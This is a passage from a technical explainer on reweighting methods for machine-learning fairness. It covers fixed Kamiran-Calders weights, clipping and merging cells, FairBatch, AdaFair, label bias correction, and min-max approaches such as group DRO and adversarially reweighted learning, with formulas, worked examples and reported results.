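The overall effective sample size can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 10% of the 10,000 people in a dataset are positive, but one group of 60 has only one positive case, which therefore gets a weight of 6. The effective sample size is still about 9,975. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) also computes the measure separately within each of two groups being compared. For the 60 people here, it is about 42. Even that overstates how much data the model has on the group's positive cases, because everything it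 learns about them comes from one person. A second positive case would reduce the weight from 6 to 3. Developers should therefore check the number of examples in each cell as well as the effective sample size.

### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. It raises the effective sample size, but Kamiran-Calders weights are exactly what is needed to equalise the groups' rates, so reducing some of them generally reopens the gap. For the ten applicants, the trade-off looks like this:

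| Weights | Men's weighted hiring rate | Women's weighted hiring rate | Gap | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran-Calders | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 8.3 |
| Clipped at 1.5 | 67% | 60% | 7 points | 8.7 |
| Clipped at 1 | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 9.7 |
| All equal to 1 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 10 |

Most of the evidence on clipping comes from medical statistics, where researchers use weights to make treated and untreated patients comparable. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, simulated 1,000 studies of 500 people in each of three scenarios. In the most complex scenario, the logistic regression that produced the weights left out important interactions. Clipping its weights at their 87th percentile reduced the average bias in the estimated treatment effect from 30.3% to 6.5%, and the standard error from 0.102 to 0.080. Stronger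 clipping reduced the standard error further but increased the bias. The best limit differed between scenarios, and when the regression was correct, clipping did little to reduce bias.

Clipping helped most in that study when a faulty model had produced the extreme weights. Kamiran-Calders weights come from simple counts, so the main reason to clip them is that a count is too small to trust, which is less of a concern in large datasets. In the simulations from *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, mild truncation of the probabilities behind the weights never reduced efficiency, but stronger truncation sometimes caused a bias that remained in large samples. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* calls its own limit, the 95th percentile, somewhat arbitrary and suggests tightening it step by step. A developer can do the same and record the remaining gap in the weighted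 labels at each step. Choosing the limit after seeing the final results would make it easy to pick the one that looks best.

### Merging small cells

Survey statisticians often merge cells when one has too few people or a weight exceeds a maximum. *Cell collapsing in poststratification* (Kim, Li and Valliant, 2008) found that merging can raise or lower the variance of an estimate and may increase its bias.

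Merging can bias fairness weights in the wrong direction. Suppose the developer merges the group of 60 people above with a group of 240 people, 34 of whom are positive. The merged group has 35 positive cases but would be expected to have 30 if group and label were independent, so each positive case gets a weight of 0.86. The one positive person in the small group, who had a weight of 6, is now weighted down instead of up. Merging is safer when the groups have similar rates of positive labels, but it is hard to tell whether they do when a rate is based on a handful of cases.

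### Computing the weights in AI Fairness 360

The open-source Python library AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) includes the method under the name Reweighing. In the original version, the user specifies a privileged and an unprivileged group, and the code computes four weights and multiplies them into any weights the data already have. A newer version in AIF360 accepts several sensitive attributes and computes a weight for every combination of their values. It returns the examples unchanged along with a separate list of weights, which the developer must pass to the classifier, or the model will train without them.

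The original code does not clip weights or check for empty cells. If a group has no positive cases, the formula divides by zero.

Among the ten applicants, no native men were rejected and no non-native women were hired, so no weights can equalise the hiring rates of all four combinations of sex and ethnicity. Survey statisticians avoid small subgroups by raking, which *balance* describes as adjusting the weights for one attribute at a time and repeating the cycle until the weights converge. A developer could imitate this by running Reweighing for sex and then for ethnicity, but for these applicants the second step returns the gap in hiring rates between the sexes to 40 percentage points.

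More cycles would not help, because no set of positive weights can equalize the hiring rates. Equal rates require the same ratio of rejected to hired weight in every group. Among the men, the rejected weight is applicant 5's alone, and the hired weight is that of four men. Among the non-native applicants, the rejected weight is applicant 5's plus that of two women, and the hired weight is that of only one of those four men. The ratio is therefore always higher among the non-native applicants than among the men.

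## Adaptive weights that close a gap between groups

Fixed weights depend only on the groups and labels in the training data, so they cannot respond to the errors that the trained model turns out to make. A developer who uses Kamiran-Calders weights to equalize true positive rates can even end up with a wider gap than before. Roh and colleagues found this when they trained logistic regressions on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute. The weights reduced the disparity in positive predictions from 12.5 points to 5.2, but increased the disparity in true positive rates from 5.4 points to 13.4. (A disparity here is the largest distance between one group's rate and the overall rate. With two groups, the gap between them is larger than this figure, though never more than twice as large.)

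The two goals conflict because about 30% of men but only 11% of women in Adult have a high income. Suppose a dataset with these rates contains 2,000 men and 1,000 women, and a model predicts a high income for 20% of each sex. The model makes 400 positive predictions for men, so it can find at most two-thirds of the 600 men with a high income. It makes 200 positive predictions for women, so it could find all 110 women with a high income.

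The weights push the model in this direction by changing how likely a high income must be before the model predicts one. Take a person whose true probability is p, in a group whose positive examples have weight w₁ and whose negative examples have weight w₀. In the weighted data, that probability becomes

p w₁ / (p w₁ + (1 − p) w₀)

which is above one half when p is above w₀ / (w₀ + w₁). On Adult, w₁ and w₀ are about 2.19 and 0.85 for women, and 0.79 and 1.09 for men. A model that fits the weighted data well and can tell the sexes apart will therefore predict a high income for women above a probability of about 28%, and for men above about 58%. It finds more of the high-income women and fewer of the high-income men. Since the original gap was small, the weights probably overshot and left men with the lower true positive rate.

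On COMPAS, the same method reduced the gap in true positive rates from 23.9 points to 13.7. Which of these results to expect is hard to predict, so the developer has to train a model and then measure the gap. Adaptive methods measure it during training.

### FairBatch for equal opportunity

FairBatch, a sampling method by Roh and colleagues, starts by giving every example the same chance of being sampled. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), it computes the model's average loss on each group's positive examples. It then raises the sampling probability of the group with the higher loss by a small step α, lowers the other group's by the same amount, and trains for another epoch. Negative examples keep their original probability. In the programming library PyTorch, a developer can add FairBatch by replacing the single line of code that selects batches.

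The method amounts to two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Let L₁₀(θ) be the average loss on positive examples in group 0, L₁₁(θ) the average loss on positive examples in group 1, and L₀(θ) the average loss on all negative examples. Let q be the share of positive examples in the data, and λ the probability of drawing a positive example from group 0. The inner problem is ordinary training with a weighted loss:

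θ(λ) = the θ that minimises λ L₁₀(θ) + (q − λ) L₁₁(θ) + (1 − q) L₀(θ)

The outer problem is to choose the λ between 0 and q that minimises the gap in the resulting model:

| L₁₀(θ(λ)) − L₁₁(θ(λ)) |

Training a model to completion for every candidate λ would be slow. FairBatch instead updates λ as training goes on:

λ(new) = λ(old) − α × sign(L₁₁ − L₁₀)

The sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. When group 0 has the higher loss, the sign is −1 and λ rises. (The sentence below this formula in the FairBatch paper gives the direction the wrong way round, but the paper's pseudocode agrees with the formula.)

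Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, of which 400 are positive, and 100 of those positives belong to group 0. After an epoch, the average loss on positives is 0.30 in group 0 and 0.18 in group 1. With α set to 0.01, one update has the following effect on a batch of 200:

| Cell | Examples | Average loss | Probability before | Probability after | In the batch before | In the batch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
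| Positive, group 0 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 20 | 22 |
| Positive, group 1 | 300 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 60 | 58 |
| Negative, both groups | 600 | not used | 0.60 | 0.60 | 120 | 120 |

In terms of a weighted loss, each positive example in group 0 now has a weight of 1.1 and each positive example in group 1 has a weight of 0.97. If group 0 still has the higher loss after the next epoch, its probability rises to 0.12.

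The step is the same size whether the losses differ by 0.12 or by 0.001, so the choice of α matters. With a large α, λ oscillates around the best value. With an α of 0.0001, the change in the table would take 100 epochs. Roh and colleagues chose α by cross-validation from values between 0.0001 and 0.05. A developer can also set a tolerance and update λ only while the disparity exceeds it, which gives up some fairness to keep more accuracy.

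### Equalized odds, demographic parity and more than two groups

Equalized odds requires a second probability, which divides the negative examples between the groups. After each epoch the program computes the difference in loss between groups among positives and among negatives, and corrects only the larger difference. Suppose 150 of the 600 negatives above belong to group 0, and the average loss on negatives is 0.10 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1. The difference of 0.15 is larger than the 0.12 among positives, so the program lowers the probability of drawing a group 0 negative from 0.15 to 0.14 and leaves the probability for positives unchanged until a later epoch. Finding the best change to both probabilities at once would require second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation for a large model.

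For demographic parity, FairBatch shifts sampling between the positives and negatives of the same group. It computes every example's loss as if the label were positive, so a high loss means the model is far from a positive prediction. It compares the groups' losses separately among recorded negatives and recorded positives, then acts on the larger difference. When group 0 has the higher loss, FairBatch draws either fewer negatives from group 0 or more from group 1. Kamiran-Calders weights make the same kind of shift, but only once, before training.

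With more than two groups, FairBatch saves time by comparing each group only with the next one in the list, so small differences can add up. If a developer uses five income bands and each band's loss is within 0.02 of the next band's, the losses of the first and last bands may still differ by 0.08.

### When the method is sure to converge

For equal opportunity with two groups, Roh and colleagues prove that λ approaches its best value. Raising λ puts more weight on group 0's positives, so the difference L₁₀ − L₁₁ never rises. The gap therefore shrinks as λ rises towards the best value and grows after it, and the sign of the difference always shows whether to raise or lower λ. After t updates, the distance from the best value is at most the larger of α and the starting distance minus tα. If λ starts at 0.10, the best value is 0.16 and α is 0.01, five updates bring λ within 0.01 of the best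 value.

The proof requires the inner training problem to be well behaved, which it nearly always is for logistic regression. It does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, or any case with two or more probabilities to adjust, which excludes equalized odds and demographic parity even for two groups. The proof also assumes that the model has finished training at each value of λ, but in practice λ changes after a single epoch. Even the best λ only gives the smallest gap that this kind of weighting can achieve, which may not be zero.

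Another problem is that FairBatch compares losses, while developers usually care about error rates. With the standard logistic loss, a positive example has a loss of 0.51 if the model gives it a probability of 60%, and 0.11 at 90%. Both predictions are correct at a threshold of one half. If the model gives one group's positives 60% and the other's 90%, FairBatch will keep shifting weight to the first group, although both groups have a false negative rate of zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, cite FairBatch among the methods that rely on substitute measures like this, and argue that the mismatch reduces performance and makes convergence less stable.

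### Results on COMPAS, Adult and synthetic data

Roh and colleagues tested FairBatch with logistic regression on COMPAS, Adult and 3,000 synthetic examples, using ten random seeds and separate test sets. Sex was the sensitive attribute in both real datasets. The table gives averages before and after FairBatch.

| Dataset | Target | Disparity before | Disparity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
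|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Equal opportunity | 23.9 points | 2.2 points | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| COMPAS | Equalized odds | 23.9 points | 5.2 points | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity | 19.2 points | 3.6 points | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Adult | Equal opportunity | 5.4 points | 1.1 points | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Adult | Equalized odds | 5.6 points | 3.6 points | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| Adult | Demographic parity | 12.5 points | 1.0 point | 84.5% | 82.3% |
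| Synthetic | Equal opportunity | 11.5 points | 1.2 points | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Synthetic | Equalized odds | 11.5 points | 3.8 points | 88.5% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic | Demographic parity | 25.7 points | 4.0 points | 88.5% | 79.4% |

On COMPAS, the improvement did not reduce accuracy, but the remaining demographic parity disparity varied considerably between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On Adult, reweighting for demographic parity lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, roughly a quarter of the model's original gain over predicting a low income for everyone.

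The largest loss was 9.1 points, for demographic parity on the synthetic data. Roh and colleagues generated each person's group from the same features that predict the label, so the share of positive labels differs greatly between groups. A model that predicts positives at equal rates across groups must therefore misclassify many people. FairBatch was also less successful with equalized odds, where it corrects one difference at a time. Its disparity of 3.8 points on the synthetic data was no better than that of Kamiran-Calders weights.

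FairBatch can also adjust a model that has already been trained. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two image-recognition networks to predict a person's age band from a photograph, with race as the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds disparity fell from 31.1 points to 22.0 in one network and from 29.4 to 20.2 in the other, without a loss of accuracy. Cutting each racial group's data to the size of the smallest group's reduced the disparities further, to 13.9 and 16.8 points, but left accuracy below 50%.

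### AdaFair

Other methods update weights between models instead of between epochs. Boosting builds a classifier from a series of very simple ones, which vote on each prediction. After each round it raises the weights of the examples that the latest simple classifier got wrong, so that the next one concentrates on them. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019), in *AdaFair*, add a further increase for the group with the higher error rate. The new weight of a misclassified example is

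w(new) = w(old) × e^(a c) × (1 + u) / Z

where a is the latest classifier's voting weight, c is its confidence in the wrong prediction, and Z rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The fairness term u is the gap between the groups' error rates among examples with the same label. It applies only to the group that is worse off, and is zero for everyone else. If the model so far misses 40% of high-income women and 25% of high-income men, each high-income woman whom the latest classifier gets wrong has her weight multiplied by an extra 1.15.

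AdaFair measures the gap between groups on the combined vote of all the classifiers trained so far. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi measured it on only the latest classifier, the weights fluctuated from round to round and the final disparities were much larger on all four of their datasets.

After 200 rounds, AdaFair keeps the number of classifiers that gives the lowest sum of the remaining gaps and the balanced error, which is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. This guards against a model that has no gap because it predicts a negative for nearly everyone. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi tested AdaFair on a census dataset of 299,285 people, only 6% of whom had a high income. AdaFair and an earlier reweighting method both reduced the sum of the two gaps to about 2 points, from 28 with ordinary boosting. But the earlier method correctly identified fewer than 20% of high-income people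 in either group, while AdaFair identified more than 80%.

The original method targets equalized odds. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) extends it to demographic parity and equal opportunity. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) also uses reweighting and states that it gives no formal guarantee about the final classifier.

### Label bias correction

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a method for data in which someone who meant to label people accurately was biased against a group. For demographic parity, each group g has a coefficient μ, which starts at zero. The program trains a model, measures the group's rate of positive predictions, and updates the coefficient:

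μ(new) = μ(old) − η × (rate in group g − overall rate)

where η is a step size. Positive examples in the group then get a weight of e^μ / (1 + e^μ) and negative examples a weight of 1 / (1 + e^μ), and the program retrains the whole model. If a group's rate is 10 points below the overall rate and η is 1, the first update sets μ to 0.1. The weights change from 0.5 each to 0.525 for positives and 0.475 for negatives. Unlike in FairBatch, the steps get smaller as the gap closes.

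Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right coefficients, training on the biased labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count more than others. The proof assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure and that the biased labels are as close to them as the amount of bias allows. For demographic parity, the first assumption means that the groups have equal base rates. If one group actually has a higher rate of postpartum depression, the method will treat accurate records as biased and reweight them.

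When the assumptions hold, the method can recover most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Jiang and Nachum took a standard set of handwritten digits and relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 88.2% without weights and 96.2% with them, compared with 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. The researchers gave the method the true share of 2s as a target, which is information developers rarely have.

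On the Adult dataset, with four overlapping groups based on sex and race, adaptive weighting cut the demographic parity violation from 11.7 points to 0.4, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On Communities and Crime, the violation fell from 42.1 points to 1.1, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. The task was to identify the 30% of communities with the most crime, so predicting low crime everywhere would have had about the same error rate and no violation.

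Both methods need much more training than FairBatch. Roh and colleagues compared them for equal opportunity, after adapting AdaFair to that measure.

| Method | Disparity on Adult | Training time on Adult | Training time on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 5.4 points | 23 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Kamiran-Calders weights | 13.4 points | 10 seconds | 7 seconds |
| AdaFair | 3.8 points | 792 seconds | 215 seconds |
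| Label bias correction | 1.1 points | 558 seconds | 94 seconds |
| FairBatch | 1.1 points | 47 seconds | 3 seconds |

Label bias correction matched FairBatch on Adult and did better on equalized odds, with a disparity of 2.7 points against 3.6. Ten minutes is acceptable for a small model, but retraining for every update is rarely practical when a network takes days to train.

### Later tests and criticisms of FairBatch

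A less favourable test of FairBatch comes from Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*. They added label bias to three sets of face images and trained each method three times. At the lower of two levels of bias, the results were mixed:

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
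| UTKFace | Ordinary | 84.8% | 6.2 points | 8.8 points |
| UTKFace | FairBatch | 80.3% | 8.2 points | 12.3 points |
| FairFace | Ordinary | 71.6% | 17.0 points | 19.8 points |
| FairFace | FairBatch | 68.5% | 13.9 points | 16.8 points |

On the third set, FairBatch slightly raised accuracy at the lower level of bias but reduced it by 4.1 points at the higher level. The wider gaps on UTKFace may be due to chance, because the equal opportunity gap had a standard deviation of 6.9 points over only three runs. The researchers' own method also had an advantage in the comparison, because it used a small set of examples with unbiased labels. Poor results are still plausible, because FairBatch calculates its losses from the recorded labels and may shift weight towards the wrong cell when those labels are wrong for one group.

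Another weakness is that FairBatch measures the gap on the training data, and a model can close the gap there without closing it for new people. Jiang and Nachum suggest measuring it on a separate validation set instead. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that balancing the groups within each batch reduced disparities on test data from Adult and COMPAS for several existing fairness methods.

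How often to measure the gap is also a trade-off. A FairBatch batch takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, partly because the method measures the gap on all the training data. *FairGrad* (2022) describes a method that saves this time by updating weights after every batch, using only the examples in that batch. In the batch of 200 above, group 0 has about 20 positives, so one more missed positive raises its false negative rate by about five percentage points. FairGrad still reduced disparities at every batch size tested on a set of celebrity photographs, but the paper recommends larger batches because their results varied slightly less.

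Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, raise a more basic objection to weights that depend on both group and label, as FairBatch's do. Such weights may produce a model that a developer could improve for one group without making it worse for any other. This cannot happen with weights that depend on group alone, provided training finds the best solution. The training objective is then a weighted sum of the groups' average losses, so if another model lowered one group's loss without raising any other's, it would have a lower total, and the solution found would not be the best. This argument does not apply when a group's positives and negatives have different weights, because the objective no longer contains the group's average loss.

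The objection shows that a guarantee is missing, but the paper demonstrates actual waste in a different technique, which adds a fairness penalty to the loss. Tanji and colleagues propose a two-level method that, like FairBatch, searches for the weights that minimise a chosen disparity, but gives everyone in a group the same weight. Using one weight per group rules out some models with smaller gaps, because the developer cannot rebalance positives and negatives within a group.

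## Adaptive weights that favour the worst-off group

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) found in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* that a method can narrow a gap between groups while making predictions worse for the group it should help. On the Adult dataset, Min-Diff, which penalises differences between groups during training, kept the gap in false positive rates between the sexes to at most 5 points. However, the AUC of the worst-off group was 0.835, compared with 0.867 for ordinary training.

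A different aim is to make the highest group loss as low as possible. If L_g(θ) is the model's average loss on group g, the min-max objective is

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.48 for both groups, while another has 0.45 for one group and 0.20 for the other. A method that closes gaps selects the first model, even though the second, which the min-max objective selects, is better for both groups. However, the min-max objective does not account for group sizes, so it will select a model that is clearly worse for 9,000 people if it is slightly better for the 1,000 who are worst off.

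Reweighting can solve this problem because the objective has an equivalent form with weights:

min over θ of [ max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) ]

where the group weights q_g are not negative and add up to 1. For any given model, the weights that make the sum largest put everything on the group with the highest loss, so the two forms agree. Training then alternates between shifting weight towards groups with high losses and improving the model under the new weights.

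### Drawing the next example from the worst-off group

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, give all the weight to one group at a time. They set aside a comparison set with examples from every group, then repeat these steps:

1. Compute the current model's average loss on each group in the comparison set.
2. Pick the group with the highest loss.
3. Draw a new training example from that group.
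4. Take one gradient step to reduce the loss on that example.

If three income bands have losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every draw comes from the band with a loss of 0.5 until its loss falls below another band's. The final model uses the average of the parameters from all steps.

After T steps, the expected highest group loss is at most

(lowest achievable highest loss) + WL/√T + 2R

Here W is the maximum distance between the parameters and their starting point, L bounds the size of the gradient, and R bounds the error in measuring group losses on the comparison set. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the middle term but does not reduce R, which depends on how many examples the smallest group has. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound for group distributionally robust optimization, described below.

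The proof requires fresh examples from each group and a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with no separate local minima, as in linear and logistic regression. If a developer reuses the same training data, the same rate holds only for losses on that data. Abernethy and colleagues also give a faster version, whose error on the training data shrinks in proportion to 1/T. It keeps a weight for every group and goes through all the data at each step.

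In their largest experiment, Abernethy and colleagues predicted readmission from 101,766 hospital records of patients with diabetes, grouped into five age bands. Active sampling lowered both the loss and the error rate of the two oldest bands compared with ordinary training. Test error rates still ranged from 32.0% for patients under 50 to 36.5% for those in their seventies. The highest loss in any band was 0.646, about the same as with one earlier min-max method and slightly below the 0.656 of another.

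Active sampling's main advantage over the earlier methods was speed. On a survey of drug use with 1,885 people, one earlier method had to process about 10 million data points before it converged. Active sampling reached practically the same highest group loss, 0.589, much sooner, especially with a comparison set of only 20 people per group.

The group with the highest loss can differ from the group with the highest error rate. When Abernethy and colleagues applied their faster version to COMPAS, Black defendants had the highest loss, but white defendants had the highest error rate, 33.7% against 33.1%. A developer who cares about worst-group accuracy therefore has to measure it separately.

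### A bonus for uncertainty about small groups

Always choosing the group with the highest measured loss can go wrong early on, when a group's loss is measured on only a handful of examples. A group whose loss looks low by chance then gets no more data, so the mistake is never corrected. In *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021) borrow a remedy from research on repeated choices under uncertainty, which is to judge each option by the best value the data plausibly allow. Here, that means choosing the group whose loss could be highest.

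Their method is for a developer who is still collecting data and can choose which group to sample next. In each round, the program trains a model on the examples collected so far and scores every group. It draws two examples from the group with the highest score, one for training and one for measuring that group's loss. If any group falls below a minimum number of examples, the program samples that group instead. The practical version of the score is

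score = measured loss + c/√N

where N is the number of examples from the group and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 0.1, group A has 400 examples and a loss of 0.30, and group B has 4 examples and a loss of 0.27. The scores are 0.305 for A and 0.32 for B, so the program samples B despite its lower measured loss. If neither loss changes, B's score falls to 0.303 at nine examples, and sampling returns to A.

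For common types of model, Shekhar and colleagues prove that the gap between the highest group loss and its best possible value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples collected. They also show that no adaptive sampling scheme can guarantee a faster rate in general. Their proof does not need a convex loss, unlike the proof for active sampling, but it assumes that the program can find the best model for the data at every round. It also assumes that giving a group more weight always improves the model for that group, and that the best model for any one group does worse on every other group. The last two assumptions together imply that the best mix of data gives all groups the same loss.

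Abernethy and colleagues object that the condition on each group's best model rarely holds, and that it never held in their experiments. It fails whenever one group is so hard to predict that even a model built only for that group does better on another group. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Shekhar and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy under four sampling methods. The "greedy" method always samples from the group with the highest measured loss, without a bonus.

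| Dataset and groups | With bonus | Greedy | Equal numbers | As in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, five ethnic groups | 94.6% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| Adult, race and sex combined | 80.1% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| German Credit, sex | 72.1% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 71.5% |

On UTKFace, where the task was to predict a person's sex from a photograph, the model was least accurate for Asian people, who made up only 14% of the images. Both adaptive methods corrected this shortage. The bonus made the results steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points against 1.2 for greedy sampling, but did not raise average performance. On synthetic data, greedy sampling often settled on the wrong mix of groups.

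The gain on Adult was tiny because white men were the group with the lowest accuracy and already made up 63% of the data. A logistic regression can reach only about 80.5% accuracy on white men even when trained on them alone. On German Credit, accuracy varied by more than 3 points from one split of the data to the next, far more than it differed between methods.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

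Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes the weights gradually instead of switching from group to group. The name refers to a model that should do well under any mix of the groups, and the worst possible mix consists entirely of the worst-off group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version that works with large neural networks. All groups start with equal weights. At each step, the program estimates group losses from a small batch and updates the weights:

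q_g(new) = q_g(old) × e^(η L_g) / Z

where η is a step size and Z rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. For three income bands and a step size of 1, one update looks like this:

| Income band | Loss | Old weight | e^loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.29 |

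The updates compound, so if the losses did not change, the low-income band would have 84% of the weight after ten steps. With a step size of 0.1, its weight would grow more slowly, reaching only 34% after the first update. These weights apply to whole groups, so when a small band and a large band have the same weight, each person in the small band counts for more.

For convex losses with bounded values and gradients, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, again for the average of the models from all steps. The bound also grows with the number of groups, which is a reason not to divide income into many narrow bands. The proof does not cover neural networks. In practice, the method added less than 5% to neural networks' training time.

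In convex problems, some set of fixed weights would produce the same model as the min-max solution, but a developer would have to solve the min-max problem to find them. In non-convex problems, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which the min-max solution has a highest loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a highest loss of 1.0.

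Their main experiments used groups that combine an attribute with a label, as cells do. In the CelebA set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest cell, blond men, had 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Waterbirds contains images of water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its groups depend on whether the sentence contains a word such as "never". The comparison included fixed weights that gave every group equal influence.

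| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| CelebA | Fixed weights | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Waterbirds | Fixed weights | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Fixed weights | 81.2% | 64.8% |
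| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights achieved most of the improvement on the two image sets. Adaptive weights made the larger difference on MultiNLI, where giving every group equal influence apparently overemphasised the rarest one. The gains from group DRO depended on keeping the networks from fitting every training example, because the weights otherwise lose most of their effect.

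Small groups are also at a disadvantage because a model's loss on their training examples is a less reliable guide to its loss on new ones. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing groups, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. This term has the same form as the bonus for uncertainty. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

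### When the worst-off group cannot improve

All three procedures treat a high loss as a sign that the model could do better. But a group's loss may be high because its outcomes are hard to predict from the available data. Suppose 40% of people in one income band have a positive label, and nothing in the data shows which 40%. The best possible model predicts 40% for everyone in the band, which gives a logistic loss of 0.673. In another band, the loss is 0.50 and could fall to 0.30.

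Active sampling will draw only from the unpredictable band, because its loss is always higher. Under group DRO with a step size of 1, that band will have 97% of the weight after 20 steps if the losses don't change, leaving 3% for the only band that can improve. The problem is the objective itself, which counts only the highest loss. That loss is 0.673 whether the other band's loss is 0.30 or 0.60.

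*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) reproduces the problem in a simulation. As the noise became more unequal between groups, the group DRO solution moved towards the noisiest groups, while those of three other methods did not move. A flexible model can also lower its training loss on a noisy group by memorising the noise. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns of this for groups with many wrong labels.

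One remedy is to draw some training examples from the whole population. Abernethy and colleagues do this with probability p, and otherwise draw from the worst-off group. If p is 0.2 and the two bands are equally large, the band that can improve supplies at least 10% of the examples. The developer still has to choose p, and most of the examples still come from the noisy band.

Shekhar and colleagues instead add a term to their score that measures whether a group's accuracy has been rising. On synthetic data where one group's accuracy quickly reached its limit, this raised the other group's accuracy by 4 points and left worst-group accuracy about the same.

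A more direct remedy is to compare each group with its own best achievable loss. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed the objective

min over θ of [ max over g of (L_g(θ) − L*_g) ]

where L*_g is the lowest loss that this type of model can reach on group g alone. The difference is the group's excess loss. In the example, it is 0.673 − 0.673 = 0 for the unpredictable band and 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for the other. Group DRO on excess losses would therefore give the improvable band 98% of the weight after 20 steps, if the losses stayed the same.

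Because L*_g is unknown, *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) estimates it by first training a separate model for each group. If the estimate uses only training losses, it can be far too low for a small group, because a flexible model can memorise that group's examples.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, avoid this with nested cross-validation. They split a group's data into parts and hold one out. They use only the other parts to choose a type of model, through a second round of cross-validation, and to train it. They then measure its loss on the held-out part, repeat the process for every part, and average the losses. They subtract a margin for statistical uncertainty from this average, because an estimate that is too high would understate how much predictions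 for the group could improve and give the group too little weight.

On three medical datasets, their method reduced the worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods. The groups were defined by the combination of tests patients had undergone, not by demographics. The method also uses a new way to share information between groups, so the figure does not show how much of the reduction came from using excess loss.

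Using excess loss can also hide a disparity that a developer could fix. Konti and colleagues prove that, in the same population, extra tests can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it. If poorer patients get fewer tests, their best achievable loss may be higher, and a method that subtracts it will treat their worse predictions as unavoidable. Reweighting cannot supply the missing information, but more tests might, so developers should look at the raw losses as well.

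### Adversarial reweighting without group labels

Sometimes the developer has no record of anyone's group. Adversarially reweighted learning, which Lahoti and colleagues developed, trains two models in alternation. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary sees each example's features and label and assigns weights that make the learner's weighted loss as high as possible, so it searches for kinds of people on whom the learner makes many errors. The learner then adjusts to do better on them. If the adversary's output for example i is fᵢ, between 0 and 1, the weight is

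wᵢ = 1 + n fᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ

For four examples with outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The 1 in the formula ensures that every example keeps some influence.

In the experiments, the adversary was a simple linear model. It could raise the weights of a broad region of the data, such as people with certain jobs and a high income, but could not easily single out individuals. An earlier method without group labels concentrates on the examples with the largest losses, which may simply be mislabelled.

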